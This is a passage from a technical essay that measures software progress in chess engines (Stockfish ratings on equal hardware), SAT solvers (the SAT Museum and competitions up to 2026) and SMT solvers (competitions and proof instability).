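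This seems to be a mistake. Both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure software alone, and the hardware gain must be added to them. Hardware then accounts for 189 of 568 points (a third) using the CCRL figure, or 189 of 820 (just under a quarter) using the other. The split is similar in doublings, with five from software and three from hardware. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected the result to hold for longer games but did not test this.

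### What matches between versions exaggerate, and what draws hide

A plausible explanation for the gap between 379 and 631 points is that two versions of Stockfish share most of their code and therefore most of their weaknesses. The newer version finds nearly everything the older one finds and a little more, so its small advantage decides many games. The same improvement decides fewer games against an unrelated engine with different strengths and weaknesses. Developers still rely on matches between versions because these matches are sensitive tests of whether a change helps, but they are a poor guide to how much it helps against other engines.

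The measured gap between two engines also depends on the opening positions. In one-minute games reported in *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 from openings that favour one side, and 72 points stronger from more balanced ones. The weaker engine can often hold a draw from balanced openings.

Despite those draws, the match was very one-sided. The engines played each opening twice, once with each colour. From the balanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 13,475 of these pairs, lost 131 and tied 22,234. It won about 100 times as many pairs as it lost, and the rating difference was 72 points.

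If chess is a draw with best play, as nearly everybody believes, ratings may also have a ceiling. Regan's argument starts with an engine that can draw some fraction of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If that fraction is half, the engine scores at least 25 per cent, so by the Elo formula no opponent can be rated more than 191 points above it. If the fraction is 80 per cent, the limit is 70 points. Top engines draw often, with draws making up 64.5 per cent of the 243,600 games in *STC Rating List November 20, 2025*, which covers fast games on a single machine. Smaller rating gains at the top are therefore weak evidence that engine development is slowing down.

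Rating gaps don't always shrink in longer games, though testers often expect them to because more thinking time usually means more draws. Stockfish 9 gained 58 rating points over Stockfish 8 in ten-second games and 69 in one-minute games. The forum discussion *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* proposes replaying every drawn game until one engine wins.

Time handicaps are less sensitive to both problems. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17 with either set of openings. For one-minute games, *Useful data* puts the factor at 16. That must be an extrapolation, because the largest handicap in the test was eightfold and Stockfish 17 still led. Extra time also helps Stockfish 14 less in longer games, so the rise from 6 to 16 does not necessarily mean that Stockfish 17 benefits more from longer time limits.

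### Equal-hardware ratings up to 2026

Long-running rating lists show software progress clearly only if the hardware stays the same. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published ratings since 1984 but has moved to faster computers several times. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the association's ratings grew steadily from 1984 to 2018, with one jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. The association had introduced a faster computer and a much stronger engine, Rybka 3, at about the same time, so the jump includes the effects of both.

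CCRL adjusts the time instead. As a tester explains in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*, each volunteer runs the same Stockfish 10 benchmark, which examines 3,939,338 positions and takes about two seconds on the reference processor, an Intel chip from 2013. Testers with faster computers give the engines less time, so that conditions stay roughly equal. This works less well for engines that use a graphics card.

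The Stockfish project has also played nine of its own versions against one another with equal time, five seconds per side plus a small increment. The ratings in *Useful data* start from zero for Stockfish 7:

| Version | Neural evaluation | Openings favouring one side | More balanced openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | no | 96 | 87 |
| 9 | no | 142 | 127 |
| 10 | no | 200 | 182 |
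| 11 | no | 231 | 207 |
| 12 | yes | 406 | 381 |
| 13 | yes | 477 | 446 |
| 14 | yes | 553 | 512 |
| 15 | yes | 628 | 555 |

The four classical steps, from January 2016 to January 2020, added between 207 and 231 points. Stockfish 12 added another 174 within a year, and most of that probably came from the neural evaluation. These figures come from matches between versions, which exaggerate gains, but the same exaggeration should affect both halves of the table to some extent.

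Stockfish 16.1 later removed the hand-written evaluation and gained up to 27 points over its predecessor. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16, according to its release notes. Stockfish 18, dated 31 January 2026 (VandeVondele, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*), gained up to 46 more and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. Stockfish 19, out by early September, gained up to 44 points over version 18. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, scored with the help of Leela Chess Zero, a different neural engine, so little of this recent gain is evidence about search alone.

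The independent lists show much closer competition than those numbers suggest. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives ratings for two forms of chess that shuffle the pieces at the start, which makes prepared openings useless:

| Engine | Chess324 | Fischer random chess |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18 | 3,829 ± 5 | 4,093 ± 9 |
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 3,822 ± 5 | 4,101 ± 8 |

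Stockfish leads one list by seven points and trails by eight on the other, and in both cases the margins of error overlap. The same version of Stockfish has ratings 264 points apart on the two lists, although the same group compiled both lists. In early September the group had only just begun testing Stockfish 19.

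## Thirty years of SAT solvers on one machine

The swap experiment compared solvers from only two periods, so it could not show when the progress happened. Biere and colleagues ran solvers from three decades on identical computers in a project called the SAT Museum. Their collection holds the surviving winners of SAT competitions since 1992 and other historically important solvers.

Each solver had 5,000 seconds per problem and 127 GB of memory on an Intel Xeon from 2016. (The slides by Biere and colleagues give a limit of 500 seconds, but that is a slip. The paper gives 5,000, and one of the best solvers took 936 seconds on average for the problems it solved.)

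Getting the old programs to work took nearly 9,800 lines of patches. The 1992 winner, Boehm1, could not read formulas with more than 1,000 variables, and several solvers cut off long clauses without warning. After the repairs, no two solvers disagreed about an answer, so this experiment avoids the errors that spoiled the first swap experiment.

### The pace of progress

Biere and colleagues tested the solvers on problems from individual competitions and on an "anniversary" set of 5,355 problems from two decades of competitions. The table shows how many problems each solver finished.

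| Solver | Year | Problems of 2022 (of 400) | Anniversary set (of 5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 | 1992 | 14 | 831 |
| GRASP | 1997 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff | 2001 | 47 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin | 2003 | 77 | 2,142 |
| MiniSat | 2006 | 147 | 2,700 |
| Glucose | 2012 | 201 | 3,199 |
| Lingeling | 2014 | 205 | 3,470 |
| MapleSAT (a variant) | 2019 | 245 | 3,703 |
| Kissat | 2020 | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB | 2021 | 284 | 3,953 |

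GRASP introduced clause learning but solved fewer problems than Boehm1, a plain backtracking solver. GRASP's branching rule was very slow to compute. On these problems, clause learning gave an advantage only after Chaff made the rest of the solver fast.

The next table compares the best solver available at the start of each decade with the best at the end. It shows how many more problems the later solver solved and, in brackets, that number as a share of the problems unsolved at the start.

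| Decade | Problems of 2022 | Anniversary set |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2002 | 35 (9%) | 884 (20%) |
| 2002–2012 | 152 (43%) | 1,499 (41%) |
| 2012–2022 | 83 (42%) | 739 (35%) |

Measured by the number of problems solved, progress was fastest from 2002 to 2012 and then slowed by about half. Measured as a share of the problems still unsolved, progress in the last decade nearly matched that of the decade before. The second measure seems fairer because the easier problems are solved first, but neither measures solver speed. According to Biere and colleagues, most years within each decade brought little progress, and a jump came every three to five years.

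### Was there a breakthrough?

The museum was a reply to Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who developed GRASP. Marques-Silva had said in a 2019 talk, and Sakallah at a 2023 seminar, that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades.

SAT solvers have had a breakthrough since the early 2000s, if a breakthrough means a large gain in performance. BerkMin, the best of the tested solvers from that period, solved 77 of the problems from 2022, and Kissat-MAB solved 284. Laurent Simon, one of the developers of Glucose, had suggested that recent competitions might select problems that favour newer solvers, and that the 2011 problems might not show the same progress. But the 2011 problems also show a large gain. BerkMin solved 125 of those 300 problems, and the 2022 winner solved 249.

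A breakthrough can also mean a single idea that changes what solvers can do, as clause learning did once Chaff made it practical. Sakallah and Marques-Silva may have meant something like this, although the sentence Biere and colleagues quote doesn't define the word. The results on the anniversary set partly support Sakallah and Marques-Silva. Chaff solved 850 more problems than any earlier solver in the collection. Since 2008, the largest gain by a competition winner over all earlier winners has been 183 problems, by Kissat in 2020.

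The largest jump, however, depends on the problem set. On the 2022 problems, Chaff gained only 23, and the largest jump was 71, in 2005, by SatELite-GTI, which combined MiniSat with the SatELite preprocessor.

Biere and colleagues link a jump at about this time to preprocessing, but their tables suggest that most of it came from MiniSat. On its own, the 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 problems from the 2022 set, only 13 fewer than SatELite-GTI. It solved 141 from the 2021 set, while SatELite-GTI solved 118. SatELite was written when formulas were smaller, so these figures may understate how much preprocessing helped in 2005.

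With Stepan Kochemazov and Alexey Ignatiev, Marques-Silva also tested the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 inside MaxSAT programs, which look for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. These programs call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas. Biere and colleagues report that the newer solvers were no better than MiniSat there, except on two families of problems. One possible reason is that techniques that help over 5,000 seconds have no time to do so in a short call. But CaDiCaL beats MiniSat by a large margin at another task that calls the solver repeatedly, finding variables that have the same value in every solution.

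The museum's results therefore refute the claim that performance stood still. They cannot settle whether there was a breakthrough in the narrower sense, because nobody has said how large a jump would count as one. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they organise or take part in the competitions.

### How the choice of problems changes the ranking

The winner of 2023, SBVA-CaDiCaL, added bounded variable addition to CaDiCaL. It beat the 2022 winner, Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, by a wide margin on the problems of 2023 and lost to it on those of 2022. An older version of CaDiCaL without bounded variable addition helps to explain why:

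| Solver | Problems of 2022 | Problems of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 281 | 232 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 272 | 285 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 266 | 256 |

SBVA-CaDiCaL went from nine problems behind Kissat-MAB-HyWalk to 53 ahead, a swing of 62. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL went from 15 behind to 24 ahead, a swing of 39. The 2023 problems suited CaDiCaL better than Kissat, so more than half of the reversal seems unrelated to the new technique.

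Biere and colleagues suspect that the problems entrants submitted influenced the results. Several teams in 2023 relied on symmetry or bounded variable addition, and teams arguably submitted hard combinatorial problems, such as pigeonhole formulas, on which these techniques do well.

Entrants supply a large share of the problems in every recent competition. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 184 new submissions among the 400 problems, along with 116 unused submissions from earlier years and 100 problems from the anniversary set. No participant could have more than 20 problems among the 400. The 2026 rules in the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* require each main-track team to submit 20 new problems, including at least ten that MiniSat cannot solve within a minute but the team's own solver can solve within an hour.

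This rule excludes trivial and hopeless problems. It also makes old solvers look worse than they would on a neutral sample, since it removes problems that MiniSat solves quickly and keeps those that a current solver can manage. In *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues record a panel that raised the same concern about solver competitions in general. The panel added that different mixes of problems produce different rankings and that reusing the same problems encourages overfitting.

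Developers tune their solvers on problems from past competitions, and the museum's data allow a rough test for overfitting to those problems. Kissat won in 2020, and the 2022 winner is derived from it. Both teams could have used the 2011 and 2019 problems, but only the newer solver's team could have used the 2020 and 2021 problems. Neither team had seen the 2022 and 2023 problems.

| Problems of | Who could tune on them | Kissat (2020) | Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | Gain |
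|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | both | 242 | 249 | 7 |
| 2019 | both | 258 | 256 | −2 |
| 2020 | newer solver only | 248 | 277 | 29 |
| 2021 | newer solver only | 276 | 290 | 14 |
| 2022 | neither | 276 | 281 | 5 |
| 2023 | neither | 220 | 232 | 12 |

The newer solver improved most on the problems that only its developers could have seen, as would be expected if it had been tuned to them. On problems that were new to both solvers, it solved about eight more on average than the older one, compared with about 21 more on the 2020 and 2021 problems. Six comparisons between two solvers are not much evidence, and small differences can be luck. On the 2022 problems, for example, that year's winner solved three fewer than the 2021 winner.

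Over longer periods, most of the progress remains when the solvers are run on problems their developers had not seen. On the 2023 problems, Chaff solved 87, MiniSat (2006) 125, Lingeling (2014) 176 and the 2022 winner 232.

Old solvers also fail on large inputs for reasons unrelated to search. Siege, which survives only in compiled form and so could not be patched, ran out of time on 242 of the problems from 2022 and stopped without an answer on another 102, probably in many cases because of size limits in its code. Even if it had solved all 102, its total would have risen only from 56 to 158, well below the 190 that MiniSat's 2008 version solved.

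Old problem sets don't show recent progress because solvers' scores on them have levelled off. The winners from 2019 to 2022 each solved 80 of the 100 problems from 2002. Every solver in the collection from 2008 to 2022 solved 23 satisfiable problems in that set.

### The winners of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Kissat won the main track of the 2024 SAT Competition by solving 306 problems, and the next two solvers solved 290 and 285 (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, 2024). The runners-up descended from earlier versions of Kissat, according to *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a page by the Chair of Computer Architecture, the group that develops Kissat.

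Zucker's *SAT Solver Etudes I* quotes a post in which Biere named four techniques behind the win: congruence closure, equivalence sweeping, vivification and bounded variable addition. The first two find variables that must have equal values, and congruence closure does so by matching pieces of a circuit. Only bounded variable addition goes beyond resolution.

In the museum's comparison on fixed hardware, a new version of Kissat that Biere and colleagues presented in May 2024 solved 301 of the 2022 problems and 290 of the 2023 problems. It beat every other solver in the collection on both sets, so its lead did not depend on one year's selection.

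The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 problems, and the public version of Kissat came second with 321. Codel and colleagues' rankings by problem type show that the lead came from satisfiable problems. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 173 of them, ten more than Kissat, but only 154 unsatisfiable ones, four fewer. An entry combining Satsuma with Kissat did not reach the top three.

In 2026, Kissat combined with a newer version of Satsuma won the main track by solving 276 problems. The new Satsuma repeatedly adds symmetry-breaking clauses with only one or two alternatives, uses them to simplify the formula, and checks the simpler formula for new symmetries. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) reports that the older and most widely used approach often adds many clauses and produces large proofs.

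A solver can lose points when its proofs are large. In 2024, an entry that combined Kissat with the symmetry breaker BreakID came second on satisfiable problems, with 152 against the winner's 153, but did not place on unsatisfiable ones, where symmetry breaking should help most. Heule and colleagues report that one proof checker, VeriPB, ran out of time on 25 problems, which therefore counted as unsolved. BreakID's team included developers of VeriPB, so most of these failures probably involved proofs from the BreakID entry. Shorter proofs, as well as better symmetry breaking, may therefore have contributed to the success of 2026.

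The winning totals of 306, 327 and 276 do not show a trend, because the problems change every year and the computers have changed too. The 2025 competition moved to a cluster with 30 GB of memory per solver, down from the 128 GB developers were used to, which caused some runs to crash. The 2026 competition moved again, and its SAT Competition rules specified a set of 300 to 600 problems instead of the usual 400.

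### Stronger rules or better search

Separating satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas roughly shows where the gains came from. A stronger rule shortens proofs, so it should help mainly with unsatisfiable formulas. The table uses figures for the anniversary set from Biere and colleagues.

| From | To | Additional satisfiable | Additional unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaff (2001) | Lingeling (2014) | 628 | 1,127 |
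| Lingeling (2014) | Kissat-MAB (2021) | 394 | 89 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 34 | 88 |

Over 80 per cent of the gain from 2014 to 2021 was on satisfiable problems. This fits the techniques that solvers adopted in those years, such as separate modes for the two kinds of formula, target phases and local search, all of which change the search and add no new rule. Bounded variable addition, which is a stronger rule, came with the opposite pattern. (Four years of other changes to CaDiCaL are also part of that comparison.)

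The split is only a rough guide. A solver has to rule out many dead ends inside a satisfiable formula, so a stronger rule can help there too, and better search also finds resolution proofs faster. On the 2022 problems alone, Kissat-MAB solved 40 more satisfiable and 39 more unsatisfiable problems than Lingeling. Many of the unsatisfiable problems left in the anniversary set may have no short resolution proof, in which case better search could do little to solve them.

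The 2016 winner, a version of MapleSAT, switches to a different branching rule after 2,500 seconds, so its results show the effect of changing the search order by itself. Biere and colleagues saw it solve many more of the 2002 problems soon after the switch. The effect was weaker on the 2011 problems and barely visible on later ones.

Anders and colleagues tested symmetry breaking directly by running CaDiCaL with and without the new Satsuma front end. Satsuma improved the PAR-2 score by 22 per cent on the 2025 problems and by 12 per cent on the anniversary set. Calculated from the museum's figures, PAR-2 on the anniversary set fell from about 3,870 seconds for Lingeling to 2,970 for Kissat-MAB, an improvement of 23 per cent in seven years. Satsuma's improvement on that set was therefore about half as large as the improvement from those seven years of development. The two experiments probably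 used different machines, and part of Satsuma's gain may come from ordinary simplification of the formula.

The relative contributions of search and stronger rules to recent progress have therefore varied. Search accounts for most of the progress between 2014 and 2021 and for the winner's lead in 2025, while stronger rules were prominent in the wins of 2023 and 2026. The 2024 win combined both, and nobody has published an ablation separating their effects.

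Stronger reasoning also lets individual solvers solve problems that the others cannot. In the anniversary set, SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 34 problems that no other solver in the comparison solved, and Lingeling, which is nine years older, solved 32 such problems. Lingeling can treat certain groups of clauses as linear equations and solve them by Gaussian elimination. This may explain many of its 32, because some formulas containing such clauses have no short resolution proof. The 2026 winner of the parallel track still runs Lingeling alongside its main solvers to solve such formulas.

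### What more processors add

A parallel solver runs many copies of a CDCL solver on the same formula, and the copies share some of the clauses they learn. Developers have usually given the copies different settings, hoping that one suits the problem. MallobSat won the 2025 parallel track with a simpler design, described in SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025). Its copies of Kissat differ only in random seeds and in the values they try first, and a few extra threads do local search. Its success suggests that sharing clauses matters more than variety, though it beat a rival by only three problems.

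The 2026 version of Mallob adds symmetry breaking. It starts solving the original formula at once, while Satsuma and then Kissat simplify a copy (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026, *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*). Processors gradually move to the simplified copy when it is ready. Satsuma runs first because Kissat's variable elimination can obscure the symmetries. SAtRes report that this entry beat the runner-up by 18 problems. Its developers state that no AI system tuned it and that no autonomous AI wrote any of its code.

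The table compares the winners of each track, with the time limit per problem in brackets.

| Year | Main track (one core) | Parallel track | Cloud track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 306 (5,000 s) | 353 (5,000 s) | 356 (1,000 s) |
| 2025 | 327 (5,000 s) | 337 (1,000 s) | not held |
| 2026 | 276 (5,000 s) | 300 (1,000 s) | 301 (200 s) |

In 2024, the parallel winner solved 47 more problems than the main-track winner under the same time limit. With only a fifth of the main-track time, the parallel winner still led by 10 problems in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Moving from one large machine to a cluster adds almost nothing except speed. In the 2023 SAT Competition, 64 cores with 5,000 seconds solved about as many problems as 1,600 cores with 1,000 seconds, although the 1,600 cores had five times as much total processor time. Engineers at Amazon, which provides the machines, found that cutting the time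 limits to a fifth left the results mostly unchanged.

In 2025, the extra processors helped only with unsatisfiable problems. No parallel solver among the prize-winners finished more than 172 satisfiable problems in its 1,000 seconds, and AE-Kissat-MAB finished 173 on a single core in 5,000. On unsatisfiable problems, the best parallel solver finished 168 and the best single-core solver 161. (This assumes that both tracks used the same 400 problems, the only set that Codel and colleagues describe.)

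Sharing clauses adds no new derivation rule, so the limits of resolution still apply to all the copies together. The 2026 parallel winner can get around these limits only through preprocessors such as Satsuma and Lingeling, which together use a small part of its processor time.

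## SMT solvers compared across versions and years

Every SMT solver contains or calls a SAT solver, so it should benefit from progress in SAT. It also reasons about numbers, arrays and strings, and rewrites formulas before searching. Most of the gains that researchers have traced to a cause came from this reasoning and rewriting.

### The SAT core and the theories

According to *6 Years of SMT-COMP* (Barrett, Deters and colleagues), most entrants in the first six SMT competitions paired a SAT solver with a theory solver that checks its guesses. An important refinement, theory propagation, lets the theory solver set a value before the SAT solver guesses it wrong. For example, once the SAT solver sets "x > 3" to true for a whole number x, the theory solver can immediately set "x < 4" to false.

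For bit-vectors, most entrants instead translated the whole formula into SAT, a step called bit-blasting. Suppose x is a 2-bit number, with values from 0 to 3 and addition that wraps around, so 3 + 1 = 0. The formula to solve is x + 1 < x, which is impossible for ordinary whole numbers but true of a computer's counter when it overflows. The translation needs four true-or-false variables: x1 and x0 for the binary digits of x, and s1 and s0 for those of s = x + 1.

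| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
| s0 is the opposite of x0 | s0 or x0; not s0 or not x0 |
| s1 is true exactly when x1 and x0 differ | not s1 or x1 or x0; not s1 or not x1 or not x0; s1 or not x1 or x0; s1 or x1 or not x0 |
| s is less than x | not s1 or x1; x1 or x0; x1 or not s0; not s1 or x0; not s1 or not s0 |

If the SAT solver sets s1 to true, the last row forces x1 and x0 to be true, and the second clause of the middle row fails. So s1 must be false. The middle row then makes x1 and x0 equal, and "x1 or x0" makes both true, so x = 3.

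In the usual encoding, adding two 32-bit numbers takes a few hundred clauses and multiplying them takes several thousand. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of clauses for multiplication. Rewriting can avoid some of this work. For example, a solver that puts the factors of every product in a standard order turns x · y and y · x into the same expression, so it can tell at once that they never differ. Without this rule, the SAT solver has to compare two large circuits, which can take a very long time.

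A better SAT core mostly improves search. Rewriting and theory reasoning are closer to derivation rules, because they let the solver reach a conclusion in one step instead of many. A faster algorithm for the same theory is a third kind of gain, because it reaches the same conclusions sooner.

Competitions seldom isolate the SAT core, but the 2019 competition included several variants of the SMT solver Yices 2.6.2. On one bit-vector problem in SMT-LIB's catalogue of results, the standard version took 1,429 seconds, compared with 91 when CaDiCaL was the SAT core and 370 when CryptoMiniSat was. A variant with a new bit-vector component took 41 seconds, so a change outside the SAT core apparently helped even more. On a second problem in the catalogue, the standard version was the fastest, at 0.4 seconds, and the CaDiCaL variant took 1.7. Two problems are too few to show which variant is better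 on average, but they show that the choice of SAT core can greatly affect solving time.

### The winners of 2005 to 2010

SMT-LIB sorts its problems by logic, which specifies the theories a problem uses and the kinds of formula it may contain. Barrett and colleagues ran the winning solvers from six years on 202 problems in linear arithmetic over the real numbers, on the same computers and with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

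| Year | Winner | Correct answers | Time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Simplics | 166 | 10,121 s |
| 2006 | Yices 1.0 | 183 | 2,555 s |
| 2007 | Yices 1.0.10 | 183 | 2,590 s |
| 2008 | Yices 2 (prototype) | 186 | 4,587 s |
| 2009 | Yices 2 (later prototype) | 185 | 3,311 s |
| 2010 | MathSAT 5 | 185 | 4,568 s |

Nearly all the progress came between 2005 and 2006. The 2006 winner solved 17 more problems than the 2005 winner in about a quarter of the time, and no later winner beat the 2006 total by more than three problems. Two or three additional hard problems could account for the longer total times after 2007, so those times don't show that the solvers got slower. Simplics gave two wrong answers, which its developers corrected after the competition.

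Barrett and colleagues say that other logics usually show the same pattern: one solver introduces a key idea, most others adopt it, and only minor gains follow. They trace four jumps to specific changes:

| Year | Logic | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Linear arithmetic over the reals | A new algorithm in Yices, based on the simplex method |
| 2007 | Arrays, functions and integers, with quantifiers | Faster selection of quantifier instances in Z3 |
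| 2008 | Bit-vectors | Several new techniques in Boolector |
| 2010 | Linear arithmetic over the integers | Techniques specific to integers in MathSAT |

A quantifier is a phrase such as "for all x". A solver cannot try every x, so it picks values that look useful, such as x = 5 or x = y + 1. Picking them is a search problem, so the 2007 jump comes closest to being an improvement in search.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that improvements in SMT are mostly specific to a theory. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the new techniques one at a time. Yices 1.0 also had a substantially reworked SAT solver and overall architecture, so the simplex algorithm may not account for all of the improvement in 2006. Leonardo de Moura, who co-wrote the report, helped develop that algorithm. Barrett and colleagues also note that running times alone cannot show whether a solver prunes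 the search better or only searches faster.

### Solvers of 2010 to 2013 on the same problems

In 2012, the organisers of the SMT Competition ran the 2011 winners alongside the new entrants. *The 2012 SMT Competition* (Cok, Griggio and colleagues, 2012) reports clear progress only on bit-vectors, with and without arrays. On integer arithmetic with uninterpreted functions, no entrant beat the 2011 version of Z3. (An uninterpreted function has no fixed meaning, except that equal inputs give equal outputs.) In the corresponding logic for real numbers, the new winner beat one of the two joint winners of 2011 but not the other. No entrant improved on the 2011 winner in eight further demonstration divisions, though in four of those the developers had not necessarily prepared their solvers.

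Z3 won many of these divisions in 2011 and did not enter in 2012, which partly explains the lack of progress. But in SMT-COMP's ranking for a logic with quantifiers and non-linear arithmetic, even a newer version of the same solver did worse, with CVC3 2.4.2 finishing behind CVC3 2.4 from 2011.

In 2013, the organisers replaced the competition with a much larger test of old and new solvers. By December they had completed 1,663,478 runs with 45 solvers (Stump, 2013, *SMT-EVAL 2013 data release*). *SMT-EVAL 2013* (Weber, Cok and Stump, 2013) gives preliminary figures from about a quarter of the runs, with 25 minutes per problem. For each year, the table shows the percentage of problems that at least one of that year's solvers finished.

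| Logic | Problems | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vectors | 7,936 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Uninterpreted functions | 1,661 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Linear integer arithmetic | 1,470 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| Linear real arithmetic | 159 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Integer difference logic | 543 | 79.4 | 88.4 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| Non-linear integer arithmetic with functions and quantifiers | 449 | 65.7 | 97.1 | 75.1 | 96.9 |

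Difference logic allows only comparisons such as "x − y is at most 5". In the first four logics, the solvers of 2010 had already finished at least 98 per cent of the problems, so the number of solved problems could hardly rise. But across all logics, the share of runs that finished in under a second rose from 70 to 84 per cent, although the mix of solvers also changed.

The swings in the last row are almost certainly due to which solvers took part. Only CVC3 and Z3 appear to have supported that logic, and the two Z3 versions in the evaluation dated from 2011 and 2013. CVC3 by itself solved 295 problems in 2010 and 337 in 2012, and Z3 by itself solved 435 in 2013. The rise of 31 percentage points from 2010 to 2013 therefore comes from comparing two different programs.

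Newer versions also failed on problems that older ones had solved. The 2011 version of Z3 finished 15 problems that none of the other 44 solvers finished, including the 2013 version of Z3. The 2013 version was the only solver to finish another 21.

### The record up to 2026

Schurr, Bobot and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library*, combined the competition results from 2005 to 2025 in one database. The competition used six generations of hardware in that period, so its running times are not directly comparable. Maintainers have also removed some problems and moved others to a different logic.

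To account for changes in hardware, Schurr and colleagues compare the proportions between each solver's times on different problems. If one solver needs 10, 20 and 40 seconds for three problems and another needs 5, 10 and 20, the two count as identical, because a machine twice as fast would produce the same difference. The correction is only approximate because they count every unsolved problem as 40 minutes on any machine. The measure shows how similar two solvers are, so a large difference between two versions does not necessarily mean that the solver improved.

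Comparing results across years can still show when a solver improved markedly. Bitwuzla, a solver for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers, did so in the floating-point logic from one year to the next. Schurr and colleagues attribute this to a new procedure for bit-vectors, which helps because Bitwuzla translates floating-point problems into bit-vectors. In the logic of uninterpreted functions with quantifiers, solvers have improved little in recent years.

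The 2025 results show how uneven the field is. The table uses SMT-COMP's pages for *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)*, *QF_BV*, *QF_Equality_LinearArith*, *Equality_MachineArith* and *Equality*, where QF means "quantifier-free". Each solver had 20 minutes per problem.

| Type of problem | Winner | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, without quantifiers | Yices2 | 3,821 of 3,821 | 100% |
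| Bit-vectors, without quantifiers | Bitwuzla-MachBV | 10,523 of 10,703 | 98% |
| Equality and linear arithmetic, without quantifiers | SMTInterpol | 1,798 of 1,936 | 93% |
| Equality and machine arithmetic, with quantifiers | cvc5 | 5,168 of 8,931 | 58% |
| Equality, with quantifiers | cvc5 | 1,714 of 4,426 | 39% |

The bit-vector winner, an extension of Bitwuzla, solved 38 more problems than the original, or 0.4 per cent of the total. This reduced the number of unsolved problems from 218 to 180, so its advantage looks larger in PAR-2. If both solvers spent about the same total time on the problems they solved, its PAR-2 score was roughly 15 per cent better. Under the new rules in Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, an extension of another team's solver can win a division only if it improves on the original's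 PAR-2 score by at least 10 per cent.

The 2026 competition also showed that gains in parallel SAT solving carry over to bit-vectors. SAtRes report that their entry Bitwuzllob, which combines Bitwuzla with the parallel SAT solver Mallob, won the 64-core track for quantifier-free bit-vectors by a wide margin. This was the only division Bitwuzllob entered that had enough competitors for a ranking, so the result doesn't extend to other theories.

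Nobody appears to have published a swap experiment for SMT. It would have to treat each logic separately, because a gain in integer arithmetic doesn't imply a gain in strings. It would also need problems in two input languages, since SMT-LIB introduced a substantially different one in 2010. Many of the strongest early solvers, including Yices, Z3 and MathSAT, were closed source at the time, so experimenters would have to rely on old compiled versions. To separate gains in search from gains in theory reasoning, they would also have to put new SAT cores into old SMT solvers, which is difficult without source code.

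### Proofs that break after an upgrade

Program verification is one of the main uses of SMT solvers. In languages such as Dafny and F*, a developer writes a program and a description of what it should do. A tool turns each claim in the description into a formula that is unsatisfiable if the claim holds, and sends it to an SMT solver. These formulas contain many quantifiers, so the solver may pick unhelpful instances of them and run out of time on a true claim. Developers complain that such failures can appear after they rename a variable or upgrade the solver, a problem known as proof instability.

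In the competition's data, the same prototype of Yices 2 took 247 seconds to solve one SMT-LIB problem in 2009 and 682 seconds in 2010, although the competition used the same generation of hardware in both years. Before each competition, the organisers rename variables and reorder parts of each formula so that solvers cannot recognise it. That may have caused the difference, though the input language also changed in 2010.

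*Mariposa* (2023) measured instability systematically. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues collected 17,043 formulas from six verification projects in three languages. Their tool alters copies of each formula without changing their meaning, runs a solver on all of them and tests statistically whether the outcome depends on the copy. The copies all have the same correct answer, so any difference in outcome comes from the solver. Testing several solver versions took more than three million runs and about 578 days of processor time.

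A later study by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, found that irrelevant context accounts for 78 per cent of the instability in existing sets of such formulas. Verification tools typically pass the solver every axiom that might matter, and each one gives it more instances to choose from. The study's filter, SHAKE, drops the axioms that seem least relevant to the claim. It reduced instability by 29 per cent with Z3 and 41 per cent with cvc5. SHAKE has to estimate relevance before there is a proof, which may be why it removes much less than 78 per cent of the instability.

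Opinions differ on whether instability is unavoidable. Some sensitivity to the order of search seems inevitable, because no method can succeed on every formula with quantifiers and arithmetic. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect that the instability users meet today often comes from engineering problems that developers could fix. Bjørner is one of Z3's developers, so he knows the likely causes well but also has an interest in the answer. *Cazamariposas*, by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, automates the diagnosis and repair of individual failures.

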